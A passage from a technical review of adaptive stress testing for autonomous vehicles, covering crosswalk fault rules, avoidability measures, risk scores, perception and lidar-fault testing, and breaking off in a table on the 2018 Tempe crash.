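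The four failures caused by the car are more informative. The first car brakes too little and comes too close to someone on the crosswalk, which suggests the driving policy responds poorly to pedestrians. In the six car-to-car failures, the second car follows the first too closely, so the weakness is in car following. The starting positions may partly explain this. With the driver-model settings in the crossing code, the second car's target gap at these speeds would be about 26 m, but it starts with only 17 m.

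The pedestrian still causes most of the failures, as one would expect when the search is rewarded for finding different failures regardless of fault. A pedestrian can run into a stationary car from many directions, and the search gets a bonus for each new one. The comparison also covers only one scenario, and Corso and colleagues report no repeated runs. In *Finding Diverse Failure Scenarios in Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2019) developed the idea further with tree search and again found more varied failures at a crosswalk than the plain method did.

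Corso and colleagues left combining the two rewards to future work. A combined reward would be easy to define by giving the dissimilarity bonus only to collisions in the RSS failure set. They tested the RSS reward with a network and one pedestrian, and the dissimilarity reward with tree search, two pedestrians and two cars, so their results do not show which reward works better. The results also do not show whether a solver could still find enough failures if it had to satisfy both.

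### Where the fault rule can mislead

The RSS verdict depends on the chosen parameter values. Corso and colleagues set the response time to zero because their simulated car reacts without delay, and they advise industrial users to choose the values carefully. The table shows how a longer response time changes the safe distance when everything else stays the same.

| Response time | Car at 11.17 m/s, stationary person ahead | Second car at 12.5 m/s, first car at 11.1 m/s |
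|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 9.1 m | 2.4 m |
| 0.5 s | 15.6 m | 9.7 m |
| 1 s | 22.4 m | 17.3 m |

The second car in the experiment above starts at a safe distance if the response time is set to zero, but too close if it is set to one second. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognised that such choices are partly political. They argue that regulators should set the parameters, because cautious values would slow traffic and permissive ones would let cars escape blame for more collisions.

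A response can be proper under these rules even when a careful driver would have avoided the collision. Suppose a person standing beside the lane steps out when the car has 8 m of free road left. The distance along the road was already below the required 9.1 m, so the sideways distance was the last to become too short. The car may then continue at full speed as long as it drives straight, even though the simulated car can brake at 9 m/s² and would stop within 6.9 m.

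Corso and colleagues list only the RSS rules about distances along and across the road. The full model also requires the car to take evasive action if the other party responds improperly and the manoeuvre would not cause another accident, and it gives pedestrians priority over vehicles on a typical residential street. The search could therefore discard some collisions that the full model would count against the car.

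The opposite error is also possible. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) points out that a vehicle may depart from the proper response in a way that helps other road users. RSS would still classify this behaviour as improper.

### How newer tests decide what counts

Several recent test methods check whether the car could physically have avoided the collision, which requires no traffic rules. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark that inserts obstacles into a car's path, classes a collision as unavoidable if no constant braking of up to 8 m/s² would have prevented it. With half a second of warning, 22% of the cases in one of its datasets and 28% in the other were unavoidable, and with longer warnings none were. Warner and colleagues similarly sort their truck collisions by the braking needed to prevent them.

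Whether a collision counts as avoidable depends on how long before impact the analysis begins. In *Teach-to-Crash*, Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026) call a collision avoidable if, at any moment in the last two seconds before impact, the car had 5 m of room to the side or enough room ahead to stop at 6.5 m/s² with 1.5 m to spare. With the same driving software, 39.8% of collisions were labelled avoidable in one test setup and 80.3% in another, which used a different speed policy for the car. A car that arrives too fast may be unable to avoid a collision in the last two seconds, even though it could have slowed down earlier. Ghazal and colleagues describe their thresholds as heuristic and the label as weak evidence of a correctable fault.

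*OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles that emerge from behind an obstruction. It tries up to 1,316 braking and steering manoeuvres from the moment the hidden road user becomes visible. If one of them works, the test is *reactive*. If none does, but one would have worked had the obstruction been transparent, the test is *anticipatory*, meaning the car would have had to act before it could see the danger. This distinction would be useful at a crosswalk, because late braking and driving too fast past a parked van need different fixes. The labels depend on the list of manoeuvres and on how the reference car was driving beforehand.

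Another approach is to rerun the encounter with a model of a competent driver in place of the tested software. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the other vehicle's movements fixed and counts a collision against the software only if the model driver avoids it. The RSS reward, by contrast, checks whether the car followed the rules but not whether following them would have prevented the collision.

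The CARS paper uses three reference drivers: the fuzzy safety model from a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, a Japanese model, and a driver that follows RSS. The table gives the share of collisions that each reference driver avoided in scenarios from CARS and three other generators.

| Generator | UN model | Japanese model | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARS | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% |
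| SafeSim | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% |
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% |

A competent driver would also have had most of the collisions from the other three generators, so the number of collisions is a weak measure of the software. The choice of reference driver matters less than the choice of generator, but it still affects the result, since only 73.8% of the CARS collisions were avoided by all three drivers. The share that the UN model avoided fell to 57.5% at roundabouts. The reference drivers can only brake, which helps less when vehicles approach from the side. Xiao and colleagues did not test pedestrians, who they say would need their own rules.

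The closest successor to the RSS reward is a highway test in *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026). A learning algorithm drives a second car and earns a 30-point bonus for a valid collision. A collision is invalid if the second car cut in or braked at less than a safe distance, or hit the tested car from behind. The test allows the tested car a response time of 0.2 seconds.

Another way to deal with repetition is to group similar failures after the search, rather than discourage them through the reward. This method describes each failure as a sequence of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking, and groups similar sequences. In tests using a two-dimensional simulator with one other car, about 200 distinct failures for each of two driving policies fell into about 12 patterns, including unsafe lane changes and a failure to brake for a slowing car ahead. Grouping failures afterwards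 leaves the search free to pursue valid collisions, but it can only sort the failures the search has found.

Neither *Dynasto* nor CARS includes the probability of the other car's behaviour in the reward. They search for collisions that the software should have avoided, whereas AST also searches for the most likely of those collisions.

Simple fault rules can still blame the car for collisions it could not have avoided. The driving benchmark *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) normally treats a stationary car as not at fault, but it counts any contact with a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, against the car. Taken literally, the second rule would blame a stationary car when a pedestrian runs into it.

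Making other road users more realistic can remove some of these collisions before anyone has to assign fault. *AETHER* (2026), a simulation testbed, compared recorded traffic, which cannot respond to the tested car, with simulated traffic that can. In recorded traffic, 98% of the 200 vehicle collisions that were not the tested car's fault were rear-end collisions. When the traffic could react, the rate of collisions that were not the car's fault fell by 0.28, while the rate of collisions that were its fault showed no clear change. Like recorded traffic, the pedestrians in the crossing tests do not react to the car. If their disturbance model made walking into a stationary car improbable, the plain reward would already rank such collisions lower.

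## Can one search cover many starting positions and traffic situations?

Each crossing search described so far began from one fixed arrangement of car and pedestrian. If the pedestrian starts two metres further back, or the car starts slightly faster, the solver has to begin again. A tester needs results for the whole range of positions and speeds that might occur, at junctions and on highways as well as at crosswalks.

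Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, worked out what this would cost at the crossing. They let five starting values vary:

| Starting value | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's position along the road | −1 m | 1 m |
| Pedestrian's position across the road | −6 m | −2 m |
| Car's distance from the crosswalk | 26.25 m | 43.75 m |
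| Pedestrian's walking speed | 0 m/s | 2 m/s |
| Car's speed | 8.34 m/s | 13.96 m/s |

The simplest approach is to divide each range into bins and run one search from the centre of each combination of bins. Two bins per range give 2⁵ = 32 searches, three give 3⁵ = 243, and ten would give 100,000.

Two bins are very coarse, giving walking speeds of only 0.5 and 1.5 m/s. In the earlier calculation of the curb fault, the car hit a pedestrian walking steadily from −4 m only at speeds between about 0.8 and 1.1 m/s, which the grid misses. A search from the grid could still make the pedestrian speed up or slow down, but the penalty for that change would make the collision seem less likely than it is.

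### One network for all starting positions

Koren and Kochenderfer trained a single network on the whole range of starting conditions. Each training run started from randomly drawn values, which the network received as input. They expected similar starting conditions to need similar disturbances, so that training on one would help with similar ones.

They also changed the network so that it no longer needs the simulator's current positions and velocities, which commercial software may not expose. As in Lee and colleagues' replay method, the starting values and the disturbances so far are enough to identify the current state. A recurrent network can work from these alone because it reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory of it. At each time step it receives the five starting values and the previous disturbance, updates its memory and, like the 2018 network, outputs a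 distribution for the next disturbance.

For comparison, they ran three other solvers separately at each of the 32 bin centres: tree search, the 2018 network, and a recurrent network that did not receive the starting values as input. They tested the general network at the same centres, then on starting values sampled from within each bin, keeping the best result.

| Solver | Collisions found, out of 32 | Average reward of collisions | Best reward |
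|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, one per centre | 21 | −193 | −146 |
| 2018 network, one per centre | 29 | −230 | −139 |
| Recurrent network, one per centre | 30 | −236 | −126 |
| General network, at the centres | 25 | −148 | −99 |
| General network, anywhere in the bin | 32 | −134 | −92 |

The general network found a collision in every bin. The most likely of these did not start from a bin centre, so a grid of centres would have missed it. However, the general network could try several starts within each bin, which the other solvers could not. The bin centres allow a fairer comparison. The general network found no collision from seven of them, while the separately trained recurrent networks failed at only two, so at least five of those seven starts can lead to a collision that the general network missed. Its failure to find a collision from a particular start is therefore weak evidence that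 the car is safe there.

The average rewards are also hard to compare, because each solver's average includes only the starts where it succeeded. Tree search's average leaves out 11 starts, which may well be the hardest.

Training the general network took about 100 iterations, whereas the separate networks were still improving after 500. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the amount of simulation. A batch size of 500,000 time steps and a maximum run length of 50 steps imply at least 10,000 runs per batch, but the paper gives the number of runs as 1,000. The 100 iterations therefore took about 50 million steps by the first figure or 5 million by the second. The 2018 network used 800,000 steps for a single starting position.

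Koren and Kochenderfer drew every starting value uniformly, so a car doing 31 mph on this 25 mph road was as likely as one at the limit. The search therefore finds the most likely disturbances for a given start but doesn't account for how common that start is. Adding the log-probability of the start to the reward would correct this if someone had measured how often each start occurs in traffic.

### Reusing a trained search

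A trained network sometimes works in conditions it was not trained on. Warner and colleagues trained theirs on a single highway cut-in, then tested it with the cut-in distance 5 m shorter and 5 m longer, without further training. All 100 runs at each new distance ended in a collision, compared with 94.6% at the original distance. The network's collisions nearly all follow one pattern, so the result shows that the same pattern of sensor errors makes the planner fail across a 10 m range of cut-in distances, but not that the network can adapt to a different manoeuvre.

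Xiao and colleagues changed the driving software instead, training their adversary against one planner and then using it on two others. The share of collisions that the UN model driver would have avoided hardly changed, falling from 88.7% with the first planner to 87.8% and 86.0% with the others. It fell further, to 76.4%, when the traffic came from AD4CHE, a set of recordings from Chinese highways.

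Humeniuk and colleagues first search over a second car's behaviour, then over the starting conditions of both cars. A learning algorithm trains the second car on a two-lane highway, with both cars starting at 25 m/s from a narrow range of positions. Whenever this produces a valid failure, the system records the second car's actions. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates its best candidates, then selects a recording and gives the cars new positions, lanes, headings and speeds. The second car repeats its recorded actions while the tested car responds to the new situation.

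Within the same budget of 4,000 test runs, the two stages together found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the trained adversary alone. Some of this gain comes from the wider range of starts, since choosing them at random also helped with one of the two tested controllers. Humeniuk and colleagues also tried running both searches at once, but this was less stable, and with the other controller it did no better than the adversary alone. When the second car replays a recording, it cannot adjust if a new start makes the tested car behave differently, whereas Koren and Kochenderfer's network chooses new disturbances for each start.

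### Six traffic situations

A search that varies only the starting positions still tests the car at just one crosswalk. In a Stanford project sponsored by the insurer Allstate, Moss, Gupta and colleagues (*Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment*, 2021) ran AST in six situations based on the US road safety agency's list of common events before crashes. They ran a separate search for each situation, using a simple two-dimensional simulator. The disturbances were errors in the positions and velocities of the two road users, with probabilities from a learned sensor-error model.

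They first compared tree search with random search, using the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) as the system under test. Each solver had 1,000 runs with each of five random seeds. The table gives the average share of runs that ended in a collision and the standard deviation across seeds, followed by the average log-probability of the most likely collision.

| Situation | Random: failure rate | Tree search: failure rate | Random: likeliest | Tree search: likeliest |
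|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection | 0.5% ± 0.3 | 34% ± 24 | −740 | −207 |
| T-junction, head-on turn | 3.2% ± 0.4 | 17% ± 22 | −24 | −33 |
| T-junction, left turn | 10.6% ± 0.5 | 75% ± 4 | −102 | −45 |
| Stopped vehicle on a highway | 2.2% ± 0.3 | 8.6% ± 8.4 | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| Merging onto a highway | 0.2% ± 0.1 | 10% ± 16 | −10,080 | −128 |
| Pedestrian at a crosswalk | 19% ± 2 | 70% ± 11 | −1.6 | 0.0 |

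(A log-probability can exceed zero here because the errors are continuous, and a probability density can be greater than 1.)

Tree search had a higher average failure rate everywhere, but its results depended heavily on the seed. The spread in merging is what would result if four seeds had failure rates of about 3% and one had a rate of about 38%. Two testers who each ran a single seed could reach very different conclusions about the same car.

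Tree search also did not always find its first collision sooner than random search. In merging, it took 292 runs on average, against 207 for random search. Its advantage came after the first collision, when it could return to a promising branch and produce more collisions from it. The collisions it found were more likely than those from random search in four situations, about as likely in highway stopping, and slightly less likely in the head-on turn.

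Moss and colleagues also tried rewarding the solver at every step for reducing the distance between the road users. This made little difference, and at the intersection the results were identical with and without these rewards. This is probably because the rewards over a run add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, and the existing penalty already depends on the final distance.

### Finishing each run with a learned policy

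Tree search completes its runs with random choices, but few of these produce a collision in highway stopping. Moss and colleagues replaced them with the choices of a neural network that they had trained beforehand to cause collisions. To keep the simulator a black box, they also tried versions of the network that received only one number, either the distance between the vehicles or how fast that distance was shrinking.

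| Solver, highway stopping | Failure rate under search | Log-probability of likeliest collision |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search with random endings | 7.5% | 0.72 |
| Network alone | 97% to 99% | −791 to −155 |
| Tree search with network endings | 98% to 100% | −0.14 to 0.44 |

The network alone caused collisions almost every time, but they were very unlikely ones. When the network finished the scenarios that tree search began, the collision rate stayed high and the collisions were nearly as likely as those from ordinary tree search. The combined method found no collision likelier than the best from ordinary tree search, but it found nearly 1,000 collisions instead of about 75, which helps a tester who wants to study their severity.

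Moss and colleagues later used network endings in all six situations. With the IDM, the failure rate rose above 99% in five of them and to 27% in the head-on turn. But except in the head-on turn, the most likely collision found this way was less likely than the one ordinary tree search found. The drop in likelihood was largest in the left turn, from −45 to −344. In several other situations, the drop was small compared with the spread between seeds.

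Moss (2021), in *Predictive Risk for Efficient Black-Box Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, raised the failure rate in highway stopping without this loss. Moss trained a simple statistical classifier on earlier runs to predict a collision from the distance and closing speed, and added its prediction to the search's reward. When the position errors had a standard deviation of 3 m, the failure rate rose from 14% to 64%. At 2 m it rose from 0.4% to 13%, although the classifier had only three collisions to learn from. Without the classifier, reducing the standard deviation from 3 m to 2 m cut the failure rate by a factor of 35, so a failure rate is hard to interpret without the noise setting.

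### Three driver models

The Stanford project then compared the IDM with two other driver models across the six situations. The Princeton model is a car-following formula like the IDM. The third model uses model-predictive control. At every step, it plans the next stretch of driving but carries out only the first action of the plan. Moss and colleagues included it as a more realistic stand-in for automated vehicles.

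They measured collision severity by the closing speed, the rate at which the distance between the two road users was shrinking at impact. The simulator calculates this speed from the drop in distance over one time step. The table gives averages over the six situations.

| | IDM | Princeton | Model-predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate under search | 88% | 72% | 33% |
| Average closing speed | 1.05 | 0.93 | 2.46 |
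| Highest closing speed | 1.52 | 1.30 | 5.60 |

The model-predictive driver crashed less often but harder. The contrast was sharpest at the intersection, where it collided in 1.5% of runs, compared with 99% for the IDM, but at more than twice the average closing speed. Moss and colleagues suggest that the missing limit on its acceleration may explain the hard impacts. Because they deliberately left it untuned to have an example of a driver with rare but severe failures, the comparison doesn't show how planning-based vehicles perform in general. The ranking of the drivers also depends on how many mild collisions count as much as one severe collision, which simulation can't determine.

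### What closing speed measures

Closing speed is easy to obtain from almost any simulator, but it can misrepresent an impact. The project measures distance between the centres of the road users, so if a pedestrian walks into the middle of a passing car's side, the closing speed is only the pedestrian's walking speed, however fast the car is going.

Moss and colleagues justify the measure by citing the UK Department for Transport's *Relationship between Speed and Risk of Fatal Injury* (2010). That study relates pedestrian deaths to impact speed, but it relates the deaths of seat-belted drivers to the change in their car's velocity, which also depends on the weights of both vehicles. If a car hits a vehicle of the same weight at a closing speed of 20 m/s and the two lock together, the car's velocity changes by 10 m/s. If the other vehicle is a truck ten times as heavy, it changes by about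 18 m/s. This difference matters for five of the six situations, which involve two vehicles.

Harm also grows much faster than speed. RoadSafe's *Pedestrian Deaths and Speed* (2010) gives a pedestrian's risk of death as 7% at 30 mph and 31% at 40 mph. A systematic review cited in the Toronto study *Effect of reducing the posted speed limit to 30 km per hour* found that each additional 1 km/h raises the odds of death by 11%. Starting from 7% at 30 mph, that rate would give about 29% at 40 mph, close to RoadSafe's 31%. Average closing speed is therefore a poor summary of harm, because a driver whose impact speeds vary more can kill more people than another driver with the same average. Warner and colleagues use the square of the relative speed, which gives hard impacts more weight.

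### One number for risk

Moss and colleagues combined seven measures into a single risk score. Four describe the closing speeds in collisions: the average, the highest, the level that only a chosen share of collisions exceed (value at risk), and the average speed of the collisions above that level (conditional value at risk). The other three come from the search: the failure rate, how soon the first failure appeared, and the probability density of the most likely failure. Each value is multiplied by a weight that the user chooses. The score is the area that the weighted values enclose on a circular chart, with a larger area indicating more risk.

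| Weights | IDM | Princeton | Model-predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three search measures multiplied by 10 | 74.3 | 48.5 | 39.0 |
| All seven equal | 13.2 | 10.1 | 22.9 |

The model-predictive driver is the safest of the three with the first set of weights and the most dangerous with the second. Moss and colleagues take this as a reason to let developers or policy makers control the weights.

Better weights would not be enough, because some of the measures depend on more than the driving. With the search measures multiplied by 10, the IDM scores 72.7 in highway stopping and 21.7 in merging. In both scenarios it crashed in nearly every run, at low closing speeds, so most of the difference must come from the density of the most likely failure. A density depends on the units of measurement, so recording position errors in centimetres instead of metres would change the score even if the car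 behaved identically. The failure rate and the time to the first failure depend partly on the solver, and a better solver would make the same car look more dangerous. Moss and colleagues suggest that future work put the measures on a common scale.

In a later talk, *An Efficient Framework for Modular Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment (MAVRA)*, Moss (2022) recommended conditional value at risk as the measure for comparing vehicles, and collision force over closing speed where the simulator can calculate force. The new framework gives a run without a collision a cost of zero, whereas the 2021 project included only the costs of collisions.

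Counting runs without a collision as zeros can reverse a comparison between drivers. Suppose one driver collides in 10% of runs with a severity of 2, and another in 1% of runs with a severity of 6. Among collisions alone, the second driver's average severity is three times as high. Over the worst 10% of all runs, the first driver averages 2 and the second only 0.6, because nine-tenths of the second driver's worst runs contain no collision. This measure combines frequency and severity without weights, but it still requires choosing what share of runs to examine. The runs must also occur at their natural frequency, or the results must be corrected for the search's bias toward failures.

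The framework separates the choice of situation and weather from the search for sensor errors within a run. The 2021 project could run every situation because its simulator was fast. With a slow simulator, a tester has to choose which situations to run, and Moss tried concentrating on those that most affect the risk estimate. In the detailed simulator CARLA, the estimate stabilized only slightly sooner than it did with situations chosen at random.

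## How are perception and tracking tested, and how do they fail?

The crosswalk and traffic searches do not run a real detector, so they cannot show which mistakes a detector makes or how those mistakes affect the modules after it. In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) applied AST to the perception software and called the method Perception AST.

In the crossing test, a failure occurs when the car hits a pedestrian, whereas in Perception AST it occurs when the software's estimate of another vehicle's position or future path is badly wrong. The search in Perception AST can't cause a crash because the scenes are recordings.

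### How Perception AST works

The recordings come from nuScenes, a public dataset of real driving. Delecki and colleagues used the 123 clear-weather scenes in its validation set. Each scene lasts 20 seconds and contains 20 lidar scans per second. A scan is a cloud of points where laser pulses hit surfaces. The dataset also gives the true position, size and heading of the surrounding vehicles, so researchers can measure the software's errors.

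The system under test has three modules, all common reference software for this dataset:

- PointPillars, the detector, draws a three-dimensional box around each object it finds in a scan.
- AB3DMOT, the tracker, links the boxes from successive scans. It uses a Kalman filter, which works much like the alpha-beta tracker in the crossing test but recalculates the weight of each new measurement from the estimated uncertainty.
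- CoverNet, the predictor, ranks a fixed set of candidate paths by how likely the vehicle is to follow each one.

At each time step, the simulator alters the recorded scan using the seed the solver picked, runs the three modules on it, and compares their output with the ground truth. The solver uses tree search with at most 2,000 iterations per scene, and the reward is the original one without the optional distance term.

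Delecki and colleagues ran two experiments with slightly different definitions of failure.

| | Single-vehicle example | Rain on all 123 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking failure | The estimated position is off by more than 2 m, or the tracker loses the vehicle | The same |
| Prediction failure | The top-ranked path ends more than 15 m from the vehicle's true position | All five top-ranked paths end more than 15 m from it |

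The researchers chose a threshold of 15 m to capture cases where the predicted intention is clearly wrong, and they say manufacturers and policy makers should set such thresholds in practice. In the rain experiment, they ignored failures that also occur without rain.

### Fifteen missing laser points

The single-vehicle example uses one hand-picked car that is turning left and gradually disappearing from view. The search can only delete laser points on this car. Each point disappears with probability θ = 0.1, independently of the others. If the car has m points and n of them disappear, the probability of the disturbance is

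p = θⁿ × (1 − θ)ᵐ⁻ⁿ.

Each additional deleted point replaces a factor of 0.9 in the probability with 0.1, making the disturbance nine times less likely. The most likely failure is therefore the one with the fewest deleted points over the whole sequence.

At first, the search deleted points at every time step. Eventually it left the first two scans unchanged and deleted 15 points from the front of the car in the third. The detected heading then turned by almost 180 degrees, and the predicted path ran opposite to the real one.

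For comparison, Delecki and colleagues adapted Iterative Salience Occlusion (ISO), an adversarial attack on detectors. ISO uses the detector's internal features to find the points that matter most for recognising an object, then deletes them until the detector gets the object wrong. ISO treats each scan separately. On the same car, it deleted 112 points, including some in every scan, and the detector never found the car. If both sequences cover the same scans, the 97 extra deletions make ISO's sequence less probable by a factor of 9⁹⁷, or more than 10⁹².

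That factor depends entirely on the assumed model, in which points disappear independently. A splash of mud or a passing obstruction would remove neighbouring points together, so 15 missing points at the front of a car could have a single cause. The model also implies that a car with 100 points loses about ten in a typical scan and keeps all of them only once in about 38,000 scans. Two scans with no missing points followed by one with 15 missing can be the most probable single sequence that ends in failure, even though it looks unlike anything the model usually produces.

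### Simulated rain

The larger experiment generated disturbances with LISA, a program that simulates the effect of weather on lidar. Given a rain rate, LISA removes some points, shifts the measured distance of others, and adds false points where the laser reflects off raindrops. Delecki and colleagues modified it to accept a seed and return the log-likelihood of the effects it had drawn. The search could choose rain rates of 20, 30 or 40 mm per hour in the heavy-rain setting, and 5, 10 or 15 in the lighter-rain setting. A third setting used the lighter rain and counted only prediction failures.

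Random search ran for the same number of iterations and also kept the most likely failure it found. The table gives one average run time for each method because the paper does not report times for each setting.

| Failures counted | Method | Scenes with a failure | Points removed from the failed vehicle, as printed (%) | Points moved or removed in the whole scan (%) | Observations of the vehicle up to the failure | Minutes per scene |
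|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking and prediction | ISO | 69.1% | 8.1 | 0.11 | 5.8 | 200 |
| | Random search, heavy rain | 25.1% | 0.047 | 3.9 | 12.2 | 60 |
| | Random search, lighter rain | 22.1% | 0.031 | 3.5 | 13.9 | 60 |
| | Perception AST, heavy rain | 51.2% | 0.041 | 4.1 | 7.5 | 90 |
| | Perception AST, lighter rain | 31.7% | 0.027 | 4.0 | 8.6 | 90 |
| Prediction only | Random search, lighter rain | 21.9% | 0.052 | 3.2 | 16.5 | 60 |
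| | Perception AST, lighter rain | 29.3% | 0.077 | 3.4 | 9.5 | 90 |

In heavy rain, Perception AST found a failure in 63 of the 123 scenes, about twice as many as random search. A scene counts if at least one of up to 2,000 attempts produced a failure, so these results don't measure the chance of a failure on a given drive. At 90 minutes per scene, testing all 123 scenes at one setting takes almost eight days on the desktop computer that Delecki and colleagues used.

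ISO found failures in more scenes, 85 in total. It can use the detector's internals to delete exactly the points the detector relies on, even if no weather would delete them. Rain affects the whole scan, and the search can only choose among random samples of rain. Delecki and colleagues consider ISO's concentrated deletions unlikely to occur in the real world. ISO is also slow, so they had to limit it to points on other vehicles and 100 iterations per time step.

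The difference in disturbance size is probably smaller than the table suggests. The paper labels the fourth column as percentages, but the values for rain look like fractions. *ADPerf*, by Pham, Costa and colleagues, shows an approaching car from the same dataset with between 56 and 698 laser points, and 0.04% of 698 is only about a quarter of a point. If the rain values are fractions, the simulated rain removed about 3% to 8% of the failed vehicle's points. ISO would then have removed about twice as many points as Perception AST in heavy rain, rather than the 200 times as many that the percentage labels imply.

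### Why the tracker failed first

When both tracking and prediction failures counted, all the failures found by any method were tracking failures. The predictor needs a track, and rain makes the detections worse, so the tracker loses the vehicle or misplaces it by 2 m before a prediction can be wrong by 15 m. Each run ends at the first failure, so prediction errors that might have followed are not observed. The result therefore depends on the thresholds as well as the modules, and does not show that the predictor is robust.

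With tracking failures excluded, Perception AST found prediction failures in 36 scenes and random search in 27. ISO found none, because it makes vehicles disappear, leaving the predictor nothing to predict. The failures from Perception AST were generally more likely than those from random search and needed fewer observations. The difference of nine scenes could partly be luck, though, because Delecki and colleagues report no repeated runs, and tree search results varied widely between random seeds in Moss and colleagues' traffic tests.

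In one failure, the software predicts a cut-in that never happens. The recording car is waiting at a traffic light when the vehicle just to its left starts to drive straight ahead. The software predicts this correctly without rain, but in the simulated rain the detected boxes appear to turn right, and the predicted path crosses in front of the waiting car. Delecki and colleagues note that this kind of error could make an automated vehicle brake hard for no reason. The car here was already stopped, so the immediate effect would more likely have been a delayed start.

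A search of the recordings might find that the tracker has lost a vehicle, but not whether the car would have hit it, because the recording car follows its original path whatever the software predicts. The other drivers also behave as they did on a dry road. Any vehicle in the scene can produce a failure, including one that the planner could safely ignore. The test uses only lidar, whereas many automated vehicles also have cameras or radar that could compensate.

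### What perception errors do to the driving

*Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) cites several earlier studies in which offline perception tests did not adequately reveal failures of the whole system. Newer experiments inject perception errors while a simulated car is driving, so that the car's reactions affect what happens next.

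Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, 2025) injected errors into the list of vehicles that perception passes to the control software. The simulated car had to cross a one-way street without traffic lights, through a stream of five vehicles that had priority. They ran 8,695 simulations without injected errors and 9,661 with them. About 1% of the runs without errors ended in a collision. The table compares the odds of a collision (the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without).

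| Injected error | Odds of a collision, relative to runs without errors |
|---|---|
| A vehicle goes undetected | 5.20 |
| Part of the view is blocked | 4.92 |
| Vehicles appear rotated around the car | 2.52 |
| A vehicle appears that does not exist | 2.23 |
| Information arrives late | 1.81 |
| Vehicles' distances to the intersection are wrong | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

These figures understate the effect of an error when it occurs, because each error was set to occur with a probability between 1% and 50%. The effect also depended strongly on the error's size and direction and on which vehicle it involved. A delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of a collision, while a delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect. Shifting the vehicles 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by seven, but no shift to the left changed them significantly. Hiding or inventing the first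 vehicle in the stream multiplied the odds by six, while doing the same with the third vehicle cut them to about a quarter. Perception AST would give a lost track the same score for either vehicle.

Nascimento and colleagues also report that the errors reduced the average distance to the nearest vehicle, but this result is doubtful. The reduction was almost as large at a 1% error probability (1.62 m) as at 50% (1.77 m), even though many runs at 1% contained no error. Something else about the error-injection runs probably differed from the baseline. The collision odds are more plausible, with no significant change at 1% and an 8.5-fold increase at 50%.

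#### Faults in cameras and lidar

*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) injected faults into the raw sensor data of Apollo, Baidu's driving stack, which combines cameras and lidar. A genetic algorithm varied the details of each fault. The researchers ran each scenario with and without the fault to identify the safety violations it caused. The table gives the average number of violations in 100 scenarios.

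| Fault | In the camera | In the lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor rotated | 0.6 | 95 |
| Sensor shifted | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |

Apollo measures distances mainly with lidar, so a misaligned lidar puts every obstacle in the wrong place, while lidar data can correct for a misaligned camera. Rain on the camera lens caused 10.2 violations, and rain on both the lens and the lidar caused 38.7. These results support Delecki and colleagues' choice of lidar as the sensor to disturb, although Tian and colleagues searched for harmful faults without considering how probable they are.

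Tian and colleagues then recreated some of the violations on a real vehicle running Apollo. They covered part of the lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, moved the lidar, and shone a bright torch at the sensors. More than 60% of the selected violations occurred again. The lidar cases recurred over 80% of the time on average, more often than the camera cases. Tian and colleagues had picked faults that caused many violations in simulation, so these results are little guide to how often violations from milder faults would recur.

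#### Slow detection and lost history

A detector can also cause harm by being slow. Pham and colleagues found that Apollo's lidar detector took an average of 116 milliseconds to process each scan in nuScenes, where a new scan arrives every 50 milliseconds. Apollo processes only the newest scan and discards the ones it missed, which were 52.7% of the total.

Delecki and colleagues then altered recorded scans to slow detection further, for example by adding vehicles, and passed the remaining detections to a trajectory predictor. This barely affected the predictions. The largest average increase in the error at the end of the path was 0.34 m, far below their 15 m threshold. Most of the vehicles in the scenes were parked, and no more than two scans in a row went missing.

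In a simulation, a car running Autoware, an open-source driving stack, normally changed lanes and reached its destination in 30 seconds. With four extra vehicles in the next lane, the share of scans that took over 100 milliseconds rose from 13.8% to 23%, and the car stopped indefinitely, even when it could have changed lanes safely. Pham and colleagues traced the problem to the tracker, which deletes an object that goes undetected for more than a second. When the detector finds the object again, the tracker treats it as new. Without past positions, the predicted path is poor, so the car constantly replans, which takes up still more computing time.

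The recorded test could not reveal this chain because it had no planner to overload. A simulation with the tracker switched off to save computation would also miss it. But the two experiments used different predictors and traffic, so they do not measure how much the feedback alone contributed.

Testers can now simulate a wider range of sensor faults. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) released 94 routines that add camera, lidar and radar faults to recorded data at four levels of severity. They demonstrated the routines on recordings, not in a driving loop where the faults could change how the vehicle drives. AST could use such routines as disturbances, but it would also need a probability for each fault, which the severity levels do not provide.

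### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a multi-lane road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the driving software had registered. The table lists the class the software assigned to her and the path it predicted.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
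|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
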